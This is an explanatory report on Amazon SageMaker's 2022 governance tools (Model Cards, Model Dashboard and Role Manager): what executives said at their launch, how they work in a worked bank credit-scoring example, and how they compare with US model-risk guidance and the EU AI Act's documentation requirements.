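# Bratin Saha and Amazon SageMaker's governance tools: Model Cards, Model Dashboard and Role Manager

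## What did Bratin Saha say about why companies need governance tools for machine learning?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells Amazon SageMaker, a platform on which companies build, train and run machine-learning (ML) models. The platform has been called SageMaker AI since December 2024. Krantz, Jonker and Gomstyn describe it in *What is Amazon SageMaker?* as a fully managed service, so AWS looks after the servers and underlying software while the customer works on the models. On 30 November 2022, AWS added three governance tools: SageMaker Model Cards for documentation, Model Dashboard for monitoring and Role Manager for access control. Amazon's announcement quoted Bratin Saha, then the AWS vice president for artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning.

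A machine-learning model is a program that has learned a pattern from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. A bank, for example, might want to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. To train a model, the bank's data scientists feed past loans and their outcomes to an algorithm, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the predictions fit the known outcomes reasonably well. To deploy the model, engineers put it behind an endpoint, a running service that receives a new applicant's data and returns a prediction. They then monitor the model, because applicants and the economy change, and a model trained on last year's borrowers may get worse even if nobody alters it. Practitioners call this drift and look for it by comparing fresh data and predictions with a baseline.

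Governance here means the rules, records and controls the bank uses to decide who may build and use the model, and to check how the model behaves. For example, the bank has to decide whether a new analyst may open the file of customers' incomes. The usual rule is least privilege, which means each person gets only the permissions their work requires. The bank also needs a record of what data the model learned from, how it did in tests and where nobody should use it, because the person who built it may have left by the time a question comes up. A model card is a structured document for that purpose. With one model, a few colleagues can manage all this by talking to each other. Most of the case for the AWS tools is that this stops working when there are a thousand models.

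In an interview for Futurum Group's *The Six Five On the Road with Bratin Saha from AWS* (2022), Saha said that he ran all of AWS's AI and machine-learning businesses, including SageMaker and the ready-made AI services. The cloud provider DigitalOcean hired him from AWS in June 2024 (DigitalOcean, 2024). Since December 2025 he has been chief executive of NTT DATA AIVista, a new AI company in the NTT DATA group (NTT DATA, 2025).

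### The statement in the press release

Amazon announced the three governance tools at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference in Las Vegas, along with five other new SageMaker capabilities. Three of those five improved SageMaker's notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code piece by piece. Another let customers try out a new model on a copy of live requests, and the last added support for maps and satellite data.

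Saha's five-sentence statement is mostly about scale. He said that tens of thousands of customers rely on SageMaker, that AWS customers are building millions of models and generating trillions of predictions a month, and that many of them use machine learning "at a scale that was unheard of just a few years ago". He also said that the new capabilities make it easier for teams to speed up the development and deployment of models. He mentioned the governance tools specifically only once, as "purpose-built governance tools" at the start of a list of what was new.

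So Saha did argue from scale, but the conclusion he drew was about speed. He didn't mention any harm that a badly governed model might do, or any mistake that better records would have caught. The missing step is that companies with more models have more to keep track of, and so need tools to do it. A reader can easily infer this, and it appears in the unsigned text of the rest of the press release.

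Five weeks earlier, AWS had put SageMaker's output at hundreds of billions of predictions a month in *AWS Celebrates 5 Years of Amazon SageMaker* (2022), which the trade site BigDATAwire carried. Saha's "trillions" may reflect a newer count, or a wider one, because he spoke of AWS customers and the October text only of SageMaker. AWS did not explain either number. The difference probably doesn't matter much, because the number of predictions is a poor measure of how hard governance is. A single busy model can make a billion predictions and still need only one model card and one set of permissions. The number of models and the number of people who work on them are better measures.

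These totals don't show how many models each customer has. Suppose, for illustration, that "millions" of models means five million and "tens of thousands" of customers means fifty thousand. The average customer has then built a hundred models, over five years according to the October text, which doesn't include how many were ever used. A hundred is too many to keep track of from memory, but far fewer than the thousands AWS mentioned elsewhere. There are presumably a few very large users and many small ones, and the argument from scale applies fully only to the large ones.

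### The conference session

On the afternoon of the announcement, Saha also gave an hour-long talk, which AWS (2022) published as *Innovate with AI/ML to transform your business*. He built it around six trends he saw driving innovation in machine learning, two of which relate to governance. Amazon Science's *Machine learning is becoming integral to how companies do business* lists the six: more sophisticated models, more varied training data, industrialization, ready-made applications for particular uses, responsible AI, and democratization, by which he meant opening the tools and skills to more people.

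Saha introduced industrialization with a story from his earlier work on self-driving cars. When managers asked when the cars would work, he told them to be patient, since a car had to be at least eighteen before it could drive itself. In hindsight, he said, the team had lacked machine-learning infrastructure on an industrial scale. He defined industrialization as standardizing machine-learning tools and infrastructure so that customers can automate development and make it reliable and scalable. In his most concrete argument from scale that week, he said that a customer might have deployed "maybe half a dozen models" five years earlier, whereas customers now deployed thousands.

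This is a better premise than the totals in the press release because it concerns what one customer has to manage. But Saha used it to recommend SageMaker as a whole. His example was again about speed. He said the drug company AstraZeneca cut the time needed to start a machine-learning project from three months to one day after moving to the platform. He did not say that a company with thousands of models loses track of who can open them or what data they were trained on.

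Saha's guest Anand Victor, who ran the machine-learning tooling for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, came nearest to that point. Victor recalled that Amazon's own security teams had doubted whether Alexa's most important models could move to SageMaker, and conceded that they had been right about gaps. His group and the SageMaker team then built what he called a secure foundation, with an isolated network, fine-grained permission controls and a secure browser for handling data. Victor thought anyone industrializing machine learning with critical data would need the same pattern. This is a decent practical argument for access control from a user with something at stake, though Victor's group was also part of Amazon, which sells SageMaker.

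Saha discussed responsible AI for about three minutes near the end of his talk. He began with a forecast from the research firm IDC that spending on AI-related technology would pass 200 billion dollars by 2025. He said this growth had brought the realization that "we must use it responsibly", a remark VentureBeat (2022) also reported. He added that none of the innovation he had described would be possible without knowing how to use machine learning responsibly. He then named six dimensions of responsible AI, which the analyst Zeus Kerravala listed in slightly different terms the next day in SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces AI Service Cards to improve responsible use of AI* (2022).

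| Dimension | Saha in the session | Kerravala in SiliconANGLE |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The system works equally for all users, whatever their race, religion or gender | How the system affects different groups of users |
| Explainability | People can understand how the system operates | A mechanism for understanding and evaluating its outputs |
| Robustness | A mechanism ensures that the system works reliably | Mechanisms that ensure reliable operation |
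| Privacy and security | No definition; "always job number one at AWS" | Use of data with regard to privacy and law, and protection from theft and exposure |
| Governance | Mechanisms ensure that people follow responsible AI practices | Processes to define, implement and enforce such practices within an organisation |
| Transparency | Customers trust the system more and can decide in an informed way how to use it | Information that lets people make informed choices about using the system |

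On governance, Saha said there must be "mechanisms to make sure responsible AI practices are being used". Under this definition, governance is whatever gets a company to act on the other five dimensions, such as fairness and robustness. That is broad enough to include permissions, written records and monitoring, so one can fairly read Role Manager, Model Cards and Model Dashboard as examples of what he had in mind. He did not say who runs the mechanisms or who that person answers to, so a company that checks only itself and tells nobody what it finds would satisfy the definition.

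Saha did not mention any of the three tools in the session. He presented four of the eight new capabilities in the press release, the three for notebooks and the one for geospatial data. The omission may mean very little, since a talk to business customers can cover only so many products. It matters for attribution, though, because the phrase about governance tools appears only in the press release, and press accounts can blur the two occasions. BizTech's *AWS re:Invent 2022* (2022), for instance, puts his press-release statement in the middle of its report on the session.

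Saha did announce AI Service Cards on stage, under the heading of transparency. In these documents, AWS describes its ready-made AI services. The first three covered Rekognition (image analysis), Textract (text extraction from documents) and Transcribe (speech recognition). Kerravala explained that each card has four parts: the basic concepts of the service, its intended uses and limitations, the considerations behind its responsible design, and guidance on deployment and performance. Saha called the cards a "single-stop-shop" for customers' questions about responsible AI. AWS writes service cards to inform customers about its own products, whereas customers write SageMaker Model Cards about their own models. Saha also announced a free course on fairness and bias mitigation, with more than nine hours of tutorials.

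### Regulation and audit

Saha did not mention laws, regulators or audits in the press-release statement, the session or the Futurum Group interview. He did not raise governance in the interview either. He talked about foundation models (very large models that one can train once and reuse for many tasks), industrialization and democratization, and automating mortgage paperwork and factory maintenance. Compliance would have been a natural topic in the mortgage discussion, but he talked about the twenty days that lenders spend extracting information from documents.

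He said similar things in other appearances. VentureBeat's *Amazon SageMaker continues to expand machine learning ML use in the cloud* reported that he told an AWS event in October 2022 that more than 100,000 customers used the company's machine-learning services and that the technology was something to harness now. In SiliconANGLE's *Amazon SageMaker helps lead machine learning models to the edge* (2020), he said that machine learning was no longer niche and was giving real business value. Both statements fit his job, which was to widen adoption. His silence on regulation during a single week of product launches is weak evidence of what he thought about it, but it also gives no grounds for crediting him with the view that companies need these tools to comply with the law.

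### The detailed case, from Amazon and from Ankur Mehrotra

Amazon gave its full reasons in the unsigned part of the press release. It argued that as models and users multiply, it becomes harder to set least-privilege access and to document each model, and that customers also need to watch for bias and drift after deployment. It then described, one tool at a time, how customers were coping.

Administrators used spreadsheets or ad hoc lists to work out the permissions for dozens of activities and roles, and it could take weeks to determine what a new user needed. Role Manager would create the access policies "within minutes". Practitioners kept the facts about a model scattered across email, spreadsheets and text files, and gathering them could take months for each model. They needed those facts for approvals, registration, audits, customers' questions and monitoring. Some had built their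 own record-keeping systems, which Amazon described as laborious and prone to error. Teams usually monitored each model separately, which Amazon said gets more complex and takes more time and resources once an organisation deploys thousands of models.

The weeks and minutes Amazon cited for Role Manager measure different jobs. The weeks are spent finding out which tasks a new colleague has to perform, mostly by asking people, while the minutes are how long the software takes to write the policies once an administrator has picked and edited a template. A good template may well shorten the asking too, but Amazon gave no figure for the whole process before and after. For Model Cards, it said that gathering records could take months without the product, but gave no figure for the time with it. It gave no durations for Model Dashboard. Amazon named no customer as the source of the weeks or months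 and described no measurement, so they are best taken as a vendor's impression of its customers' troubles.

One customer, Dean Matter, did describe those problems. Matter, a machine-learning engineer at the South African bank Capitec, said in the press release that without built-in tools, tracking models tended towards "disjointed documentation and a lack of model visibility". He also linked the three tools to governance good enough to justify clients' trust in a financial firm. This was the only reason in the announcement based on what a company owes the people whose money it holds. Amazon chose the testimonial, and Matter did not quantify any improvement.

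Ankur Mehrotra, the general manager of SageMaker, also argued for governance tools in an interview for BigDATAwire's *SageMaker Bolstered with Better Controls, AI Governance* (2022). Unlike Saha, he pointed to a change in who uses the platform. A few years earlier, SageMaker's users had been mainly data scientists. Now other people in the company were involved too, and he said control over how models are vetted was "getting harder". Administrators wanted to give newcomers the tools they need without overly generous permissions. He said records mattered because the people who approve a trial model for real use may want to see how its training went. He also spoke of helping customers to use machine learning "safely and responsibly", and said many of the problems involved were really hard.

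Mehrotra is the named AWS executive who argued for governance tools specifically. His colleague Antje Barth is quoted in the same article, but on testing new models on live requests, which she recommended to catch errors before they reach users.

### The argument as a whole

Put together, the statements of Saha, Amazon and Mehrotra amount to an argument with four premises.

1. Companies run far more models than they did a few years ago, and more people work on them. Saha stated the part about models, twice. The part about people comes from Amazon and Mehrotra.
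2. Someone in the company has to control access, keep records and watch the models in use. Saha said this only in general form, when he called for mechanisms that ensure responsible practice. Amazon and Mehrotra supplied the particulars.
3. Spreadsheets, email and separate checks on each model get slower and less reliable as the numbers rise. Amazon said so at length and Mehrotra more briefly. Saha did not say it about governance, although he complained in the session that developers who share their work by email and chat collaborate in a disjointed way.
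4. Tools inside the platform do the same work with less effort. This is Amazon's claim. Saha said of all eight capabilities together that they make development and deployment easier.

These points give a company with many models good reason to want governance tools, and Amazon would want it to choose the ones from AWS.

The reasoning is fairly sound for large users. It seems plausible that ad hoc methods break down as the number of models grows, and Kerravala, who does not work for AWS, agreed. He added that a spreadsheet may be good enough when a company has only a few models. The case for buying from AWS is weaker, because Amazon compared its tools only with email and with home-made systems that it described as poor, not with a well-run internal register or another vendor's product. It also promised less effort, which does not ensure better oversight, since a team can quickly fill in a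 record that nobody reads.

Scale is only one reason to govern a model, and perhaps not the main one. A hospital with a single model that decides which patients see a specialist has more reason to keep careful records than a shoe shop with two thousand models that rank shoes. Saha's growth figures don't reflect this difference. Amazon partly accounts for it in Model Cards, where the questionnaire asks for a risk rating that the customer chooses.

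## How do Model Cards, Model Dashboard and Role Manager work?

Suppose a bank wants a model that scores loan applicants by how likely they are to default. A data scientist will train it, a deployment engineer will put it into service, and a risk officer has to approve it. The bank must be an existing SageMaker customer, because AWS closed Role Manager to new customers on 30 July 2026, as it announced in *Role Manager availability change*.

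### Role Manager

Nobody at the bank can train a model until an administrator grants access. AWS controls access through Identity and Access Management (IAM). An IAM policy lists the actions it permits, such as starting a training job, along with the resources they apply to and sometimes conditions. A role is a set of policies that a person or program can take on. An administrator who writes policies by hand has to know which actions each task needs, so Role Manager offers templates as an alternative.

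An ML activity is a template for a single task, such as "Manage ML Jobs". A persona is a type of user with a preselected set of activities. AWS's *Persona reference* covers a data scientist, a machine-learning operations (MLOps) engineer and the machines that run the jobs. The MLOps engineer is the deployment engineer in this example. An administrator can also start from an empty form.

The administrator first creates a role for the AWS servers that run training jobs, because they need their own permission to read the file of past loans. In the walkthrough by Zappia, Sowmyan and colleagues, *Define customized permissions in minutes with Amazon SageMaker Role Manager*, the administrator does this by picking the compute persona and entering the storage bucket that holds the data. For the data scientist's role, the administrator chooses the persona, adds or unticks activities, enters which compute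 role the data scientist may hand to a job, attaches any extra policies, and submits. Role Manager then generates the policies and attaches them to an ordinary IAM role, which the administrator can still edit, as AWS explains in *Role Manager FAQs*.

*SageMakerで機械学習アクティビティとIAMポリシーの関係を整理してみた*, by 中村 (Nakamura, 2024), an engineer at the Japanese firm Classmethod, lists the policies behind most of the activities. Those policies and the 2024 edition of AWS's *Persona reference* show what each of the bank's two specialists could do with an unedited template.

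| Task | Data scientist | Deployment engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Start or stop a training job | Yes | No |
| Read and write files in a named bucket | Yes | No |
| Record experiments | Yes | No |
| View experiments | Yes | Yes |
| Register or delete a model | Yes | Yes |
| Create, update or delete an endpoint | No | Yes |
| Build and run a pipeline (an automated sequence of steps) | No | Yes |

This division is sensible. The data scientist can train a new version of the credit model but can't deploy it to production, while the deployment engineer can deploy or withdraw it but can't directly start a training job.

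The policies are broader than "least privilege" might suggest, though, because they restrict the kind of task but mostly not the project. In Nakamura's listing, the permission to stop training jobs covers every job in the account, so a data scientist hired for the credit model could also stop the fraud team's training. Access to storage is more restricted because the administrator names the buckets. But a data scientist can start a job that reads whatever the compute role can read, so the administrator has to keep that role narrow too. The bank can separate projects with tags or different AWS accounts, but it has to set that up itself.

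The administrator can also tie a role to parts of the bank's private network and to particular encryption keys. If the data scientist then tries to start a training job outside that network, AWS refuses the request. The network option is off by default, according to AWS's *Using the role manager (console)*. Nakamura found that this option changed the policies of only four of eighteen activities, not including managing endpoints, although AWS states that the network and encryption conditions pass automatically to every selected activity. An administrator who relies on the network option should probably read the generated policy.

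AWS has since changed the templates in an odd way. It now preselects an activity called Canvas MLOps for data scientists. According to AWS's *ML activity reference*, this lets people who use Canvas, SageMaker's tool for building models without code, deploy a model directly to an endpoint. The MLOps persona no longer includes endpoint management, but it includes full access to storage, which in Nakamura's listing meant reading and writing files in any bucket. If the bank used both templates unedited, its data scientist might be able to deploy the credit model, and its deployment engineer could open the file of customers' incomes. AWS's examples for creating the same roles in code still follow the older division. It isn't clear why they differ, but the bank should review a persona's permissions and edit them as needed before using it.

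### Model Cards

Once the data scientist has trained the model, the bank needs a record of it. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, introduced the idea of a model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They proposed that a short document accompany each trained model, stating its intended use, how the developers tested it, and how well it did for different groups. The groups could be defined by race, sex or age, or by a combination such as age and race.

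Results by group matter because an average can hide poor performance for one group. If one applicant in six is under thirty, a credit model could be correct for 70% of those applicants and 94% of the rest, and still be correct for 90% overall.

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections of a model card in the original proposal. The first two give details of the model and its intended use. The next five cover the factors that could affect its performance, the metrics, the test data, the training data and the test results. The last two cover ethical considerations, and caveats and advice for users. The model details include the version, the licence and whom to contact, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that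 detects toxic comments.

AWS's model card includes much of the same information, plus business details and a risk rating. Customers can't change its structure, but they can add their own fields at the end. The table follows the layout in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Cards* and the instructions in AWS's *Create a model card* (2026).

| Part of the card | What SageMaker can fill in | What a person has to supply |
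|---|---|---|
| Overview | Model identifier, location of the model file, software environment | Description, type of problem, algorithm, creator, owner |
| Intended uses | Nothing | Purpose, suitable and unsuitable uses, factors that affect performance, risk rating and the reason for it |
| Business details | Nothing | Business problem, stakeholders, line of business |
| Training | Training job, data locations, software environment, metrics | What the training optimised, and observations |
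| Evaluation | Figures from a report that somebody supplies | The report itself, or results typed in by hand, and observations |
| Additional information | Nothing | Ethical considerations, caveats, custom fields |

SageMaker fills in the automatic entries from records it already keeps. When the data scientist enters the model's name, SageMaker looks up its records of that model and the training job that produced it. If the bank has listed the model in the Model Registry, SageMaker's catalogue of model versions, SageMaker copies the details from there. It fills in nothing for a model trained elsewhere, as AWS notes in *Model card FAQs* (2026).

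To add test results to the card, the data scientist can upload a report from SageMaker Clarify, the AWS tool for measuring bias and explaining predictions, and SageMaker extracts the figures. Results by group would normally get into the card this way. The card has no dedicated place for them, so a reader may not notice if they are missing.

The automatic entries help people trace how somebody built the model, but they don't cover when to use it. SageMaker can record which file of past loans went into training, but not that the file contains almost no self-employed borrowers, or that the bank therefore shouldn't use the model for them. The data scientist has to know this and write it down. AWS's published format doesn't require any of the six parts, so a card with nothing under intended uses is still valid.

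The customer sets the risk rating to low, medium, high or unknown. AWS says a model that approves loans might carry more risk than one that sorts email, so the bank would presumably choose high. The rating is only a label, so if the bank wants extra checks on high-risk models, it has to make that rule and enforce it.

A card starts as a draft, and its status can change to pending review, approved or archived, according to AWS's *ModelCard*. The risk officer would read the credit model's card and mark it approved. But the endpoint policy in Nakamura's listing has no condition about model cards, so unless the bank adds its own check, the deployment engineer could put the model into service while its card is still a draft.

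When the data scientist edits a model card, for example by rewriting the intended uses, SageMaker saves a new version and keeps the old one unchanged. The only exception is a change of status, which doesn't create a new version. The bank can export any version as a PDF, for example for an auditor. Keeping the old versions protects the record from being quietly rewritten later, which is valuable if a dispute arises over what the bank knew when it approved the model, but the original entries may still be wrong.

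A model card can also contain outdated text. When the bank registers a new version of the model and creates a card for it, SageMaker carries over information from earlier cards. This saves typing, but a warning about last year's training data may appear on the card for this year's model. AWS cautions that a card created from the registry may have missing or inaccurate information.

### Model Dashboard

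The deployment engineer now creates an endpoint, and the credit model starts scoring real applicants. Model Dashboard lists every model in the bank's AWS account, including those not in use. For each, it shows the endpoint, the most recent batch job (a run that scores many records at once), the risk rating from its model card and the status of any monitoring. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Dashboard* also describes a details page with a diagram of the steps from data preparation to deployment.

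A separate tool, SageMaker Model Monitor, compares live data or predictions with a baseline. The engineer first has it calculate the baseline from the training data, then sets a schedule for the checks. The checks run at intervals, although Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), most of them at AWS, describe the tool as detecting drift in real time. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor now supports one-time monitoring jobs for quick troubleshooting* (2023) gives one to 24 hours as the typical interval and announces that customers can also run a check on demand. Since February 2023, customers have been able to set up monitors from the dashboard without writing code, as AWS announced in *Launch Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor from SageMaker Model Dashboard*.

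There are four kinds of monitoring, which AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* describes in some detail:

- Data quality monitoring compares the applicants' data with the training data. It would pick up a fall in average income, or a field that applicants have stopped filling in.
- Model quality monitoring compares predictions with what actually happened. For the credit model, that means checking who defaulted.
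- Bias drift monitoring looks for changes in measures of fairness, such as a widening gap between the shares of men and women whom the model scores as good risks.
- Feature attribution drift monitoring checks which inputs matter most to the predictions. If income had the most influence in training and postcode has since overtaken it, the bank would want to know why.

Suppose the engineer sets up a daily data quality check, and one of its rules is that no more than 2% of applications may lack an income figure. An alert also depends on two settings, which AWS explains in *View and edit alerts*. The evaluation period is the number of recent checks to consider, and "datapoints to alert" is the number of those checks that must fail. The engineer uses AWS's example values of three and two, so an alert requires two of the last three checks to fail.

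| Day | Applications without an income figure | Check fails? | Failures in the last three checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (first check) | 1.2% | No | 0 | OK |
| Tuesday | 3.5% | Yes | 1 | OK |
| Wednesday | 1.8% | No | 1 | OK |
| Thursday | 4.1% | Yes | 2 | Alert |
| Friday | 4.4% | Yes | 2 | Alert |
| Saturday | 1.9% | No | 2 | Alert |
| Sunday | 1.5% | No | 1 | OK |

The bank gets its first alert on Thursday. Tuesday's failure alone wasn't enough to trigger one, which spares the engineer an alarm over one bad day but delays the warning by two days. On Saturday the alert is still on, although the data is back within the limit, because Thursday and Friday still count. If the engineer had set both values to one, the alert would have come on Tuesday, but there would likely be more false alarms over the year.

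The bank can tell from the alert that more incomes are missing, perhaps because somebody changed the application form, but not whether the model's predictions have got worse. To find that out, it has to wait to see who defaults. Suppose the bank counts a loan as a default if the borrower misses three payments within a year, and the model predicted 40 defaults among the 1,000 people who borrowed in January. If 12 have defaulted by June, the bank can't yet tell whether the forecast was good, because the other 988 still have more than half a year to go. If the total reaches 75 by the following January, the bank will know that the forecast was too low, but it will already have used the model to make loans for a year.

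When the outcomes arrive, the bank uploads them, and Model Monitor matches them with the stored predictions and calculates measures such as accuracy. It can only check predictions for applicants who got a loan, because nobody finds out whether the people the bank turned down would have repaid. Data quality monitoring is therefore an early warning and can't replace measuring results.

If nobody has set up monitoring for a model, the dashboard still lists it, with "None" under each kind of monitoring. "Inactive" means that somebody switched a monitor off. AWS's launch post, *New ML Governance Tools for Amazon SageMaker*, promised automatic alerts for unmonitored models, but the current documentation describes only these entries, which somebody has to look at. A model's status can also be "OK" when its check has failed, as the credit model's was on Tuesday.

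Two limits particularly affect large customers. Model Monitor doesn't support endpoints that host several models, according to AWS's dashboard FAQs. Companies with many models use such endpoints to save money, and Amazon's argument from scale was strongest for those companies. Model Monitor also has no direct link to Model Cards. After Thursday's alert, the credit model's card would stay as it was when the risk officer approved it, unless somebody added the monitoring results by hand.

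### The tools in late 2026

AWS has improved Model Cards since their launch. In July 2023 it let customers attach cards to specific model versions in the Model Registry, according to AWS News' *Amazon SageMaker Model Cards now integrated with model versions in Registry* (2023). A month later it let them share cards between AWS accounts, as AWS News' *Amazon SageMaker Model Cards now supports cross account sharing of model cards* (2023) reported. If a bank keeps its projects in separate accounts, for example, its risk officer can read, edit and export all the cards from one place.

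In June 2024 AWS built the cards into the registry, as it announced in *Amazon SageMaker Model Registry now supports machine learning (ML) governance information*. Each registered version of a model now has exactly one card. The bank can register the credit model early with its business purpose and add technical details as the work proceeds.

The December 2024 name change made little difference to the three tools. The training company KodeKloud explains in its notes that the name "SageMaker" on its own now refers to a wider platform that combines SageMaker AI with data storage and analytics.

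AWS has not retired any of the three tools, but in July 2026 it put Role Manager into what it calls maintenance. Existing customers can keep using the tool, but new customers can't start and AWS won't add functions. Model Monitor and Clarify are in the same position. Model Cards and Model Dashboard do not appear in Classmethod's (2026) list of closures or among the SageMaker features that IT Brief New Zealand reported were moving to maintenance.

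The credit bank's existing roles keep working, since they are ordinary IAM roles. For new roles, AWS recommends giving users broad permissions for 30 to 90 days, logging what they do, and then having another AWS tool, IAM Access Analyzer, write a policy that covers only those actions. AWS argues, reasonably, that this is more accurate than Role Manager's fixed templates, which are guesses about what somebody will need. But a new analyst would have far too much access during the trial period, and the log could miss a task that comes up only once a year.

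In place of Model Monitor, AWS points customers to open-source monitoring code that they run and adapt themselves. By default, one version raises an alert when more than 30% of a model's inputs have drifted, and another when more than 5% have. For a credit model with twenty inputs, the first would raise an alert at seven drifted inputs and the second at two, so the bank would have to choose its own threshold carefully.

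A bank that joined AWS in the autumn of 2026 could still write model cards and open Model Dashboard. But the dashboard takes its monitoring information from Model Monitor, which the bank couldn't use, and the replacement code sends its results to other screens. The dashboard would presumably show "None" for every model, even if the bank was monitoring it closely.

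## How far do the tools meet what regulators ask for?

The tools meet only part of what regulators ask for, mainly records of how a team trained and tested its model. They help little with the wider system around the model, or with deciding whether the model is any good. As of December 2026, the most detailed requirements, in the European Union's AI Act, do not yet apply to credit scoring, and the equivalent US guidance is not binding.

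### The rules when AWS launched the tools

When AWS launched its tools in November 2022, US regulators had long expected banks to keep records of their models and check them. The main US guidance at the time was on model risk management, the risk being that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or somebody misuses it. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued this guidance in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also had guidance on credit-scoring models from 1997.

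When the tools came out, the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, published by the European Commission in April 2021. It already included duties on documentation, logging, human oversight and monitoring for high-risk systems. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), a paper from the same month as the tools, argued that the article on human oversight put little emphasis on the overseers' own responsibilities.

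The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was also drafting its AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in January 2023. The voluntary framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank could use model cards and a dashboard to help follow it.

Amazon's press release mentioned audits and approvals but no specific law. In its launch post, AWS listed a "model risk and compliance officer" among the intended users and suggested exporting cards as PDFs for regulators. AWS's *Use governance to manage permissions and track model performance* also lists model risk managers among the people who create cards. "Model risk" is the term used in SR 11-7, the bank supervision guidance, so AWS probably had banks in mind. But it did not promise in either text that a completed card would satisfy a supervisor.

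### The requirements in late 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three US agencies replaced SR 11-7, and the OCC also withdrew its credit-scoring guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance covers statistical credit-scoring models but not generative AI or AI agents.

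The agencies describe three parts of validation, which a bank generally carries out before it first uses a model:

- Conceptual soundness: whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense.
- Outcomes analysis: how the model's outputs compare with what actually happened.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

They also recommend adequate documentation and describe an inventory of models as common practice. Throughout a model's life they want "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge the model, the independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

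The EU's AI Act became law on 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those for the uses listed in its Annex III. Credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages is one of these uses, as the European Commission's *Essential Services* explains. Systems used only to value the house offered as security, or only to detect early signs of default after the bank has made the loan, are outside the high-risk category.

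In the European Commission's edition of the amended AI Act, *Article 11* covers technical documentation, *Article 12* logging, *Article 14* human oversight, and *Article 72* monitoring after a system goes into use. The first three were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement does not mention Article 72, which is in a different chapter, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems were postponed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 for the Annex III rules, with no exception.

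Systems already in use on that date are also exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. If the bank puts its credit model into service in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, it can avoid these duties for as long as it keeps the model. It isn't clear whether retraining the model every year on new loans would count as a significant change.

### A model card compared with Annex IV

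The documentation must be ready before the system goes into use, and the bank must keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain at a minimum. The table compares that list with the fields of a SageMaker model card, for a credit model that the bank trained on SageMaker and entered in the Model Registry.

"Possible as free text" means the card has a suitable field that a person must fill in. Since customers can add custom fields on any subject, "not provided for" means only that nothing on the card prompts anyone to supply the information.

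| Point in Annex IV | What the bank must document | On a SageMaker model card |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Version of the system | Filled automatically |
| 1(a) | Intended purpose, provider's name, relation to earlier versions | Possible as free text |
| 1(b) | Interaction with other hardware, software and AI systems | Not provided for |
| 1(c) | Versions of relevant software | Filled automatically |
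| 1(d), 1(e) | Forms in which the system is supplied, and the hardware it runs on | Not provided for |
| 1(g), 1(h) | User interface and instructions for use | Not provided for |
| 2(a) | Steps in development, including use of other companies' tools | Possible as free text |
| 2(b) | Logic, assumptions, trade-offs and what the system optimises | Possible as free text |
| 2(c) | System architecture and computing resources | Not provided for |
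| 2(d) | Which training data the team used | Filled automatically |
| 2(d) | How the team obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data | Possible as free text |
| 2(e) | Assessment of the human oversight needed | Not provided for |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance | Not provided for |
| 2(g) | Test metrics | Filled automatically, if somebody supplies a report |
| 2(g) | Signed and dated test reports | Not provided for |
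| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Not provided for |
| 3 | Capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harms | Possible as free text |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics are appropriate | Possible as free text |
| 5 | Risk management system | Not provided for |
| 6 | Changes over the system's life | Possible as free text |
| 7, 8 | Technical standards applied, and the EU declaration of conformity | Not provided for |
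| 9 | Monitoring system and plan | Not provided for |

Annex IV has 23 items if one counts the lettered points separately. Point 1(f), on photographs of physical products, doesn't apply to a credit model. Of the other 22, SageMaker fills in part of four, but a person has to complete each of them. The card has a suitable text field for five more, and the remaining thirteen have no dedicated place.

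A few of the card's text fields fit the law quite well. AWS suggests that customers use the card to record the assumptions behind a model and to explain why they chose one training objective over others. Both are close to what point 2(b) requires. The card fits less well on risk, because point 5 requires a detailed description of how the bank manages risk, and the card has a rating and a box for explaining the rating.

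Most of the gaps exist because a model card describes a model, whereas Annex IV covers a whole system. The bank's credit system also includes the application form, the score below which it refuses a loan, and the screen where a loan officer sees the result. The bank could reasonably keep the card as one part of a larger file, since fitting everything into custom fields would probably make the card harder to read. Smaller companies may use a simplified form that the Commission has to produce, but a card can't replace that form either.

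### Logging, oversight, monitoring and access

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. In an engineering guide, aai-institute points out that the Act does not list the data to log for a credit model, and suggests practices that would help, including drift detection and keeping identifiable versions of datasets. SageMaker can cover some of this with its stored predictions and training records. But if a loan officer overrules a score, the bank's own loan software has to record that, because it happens outside SageMaker.

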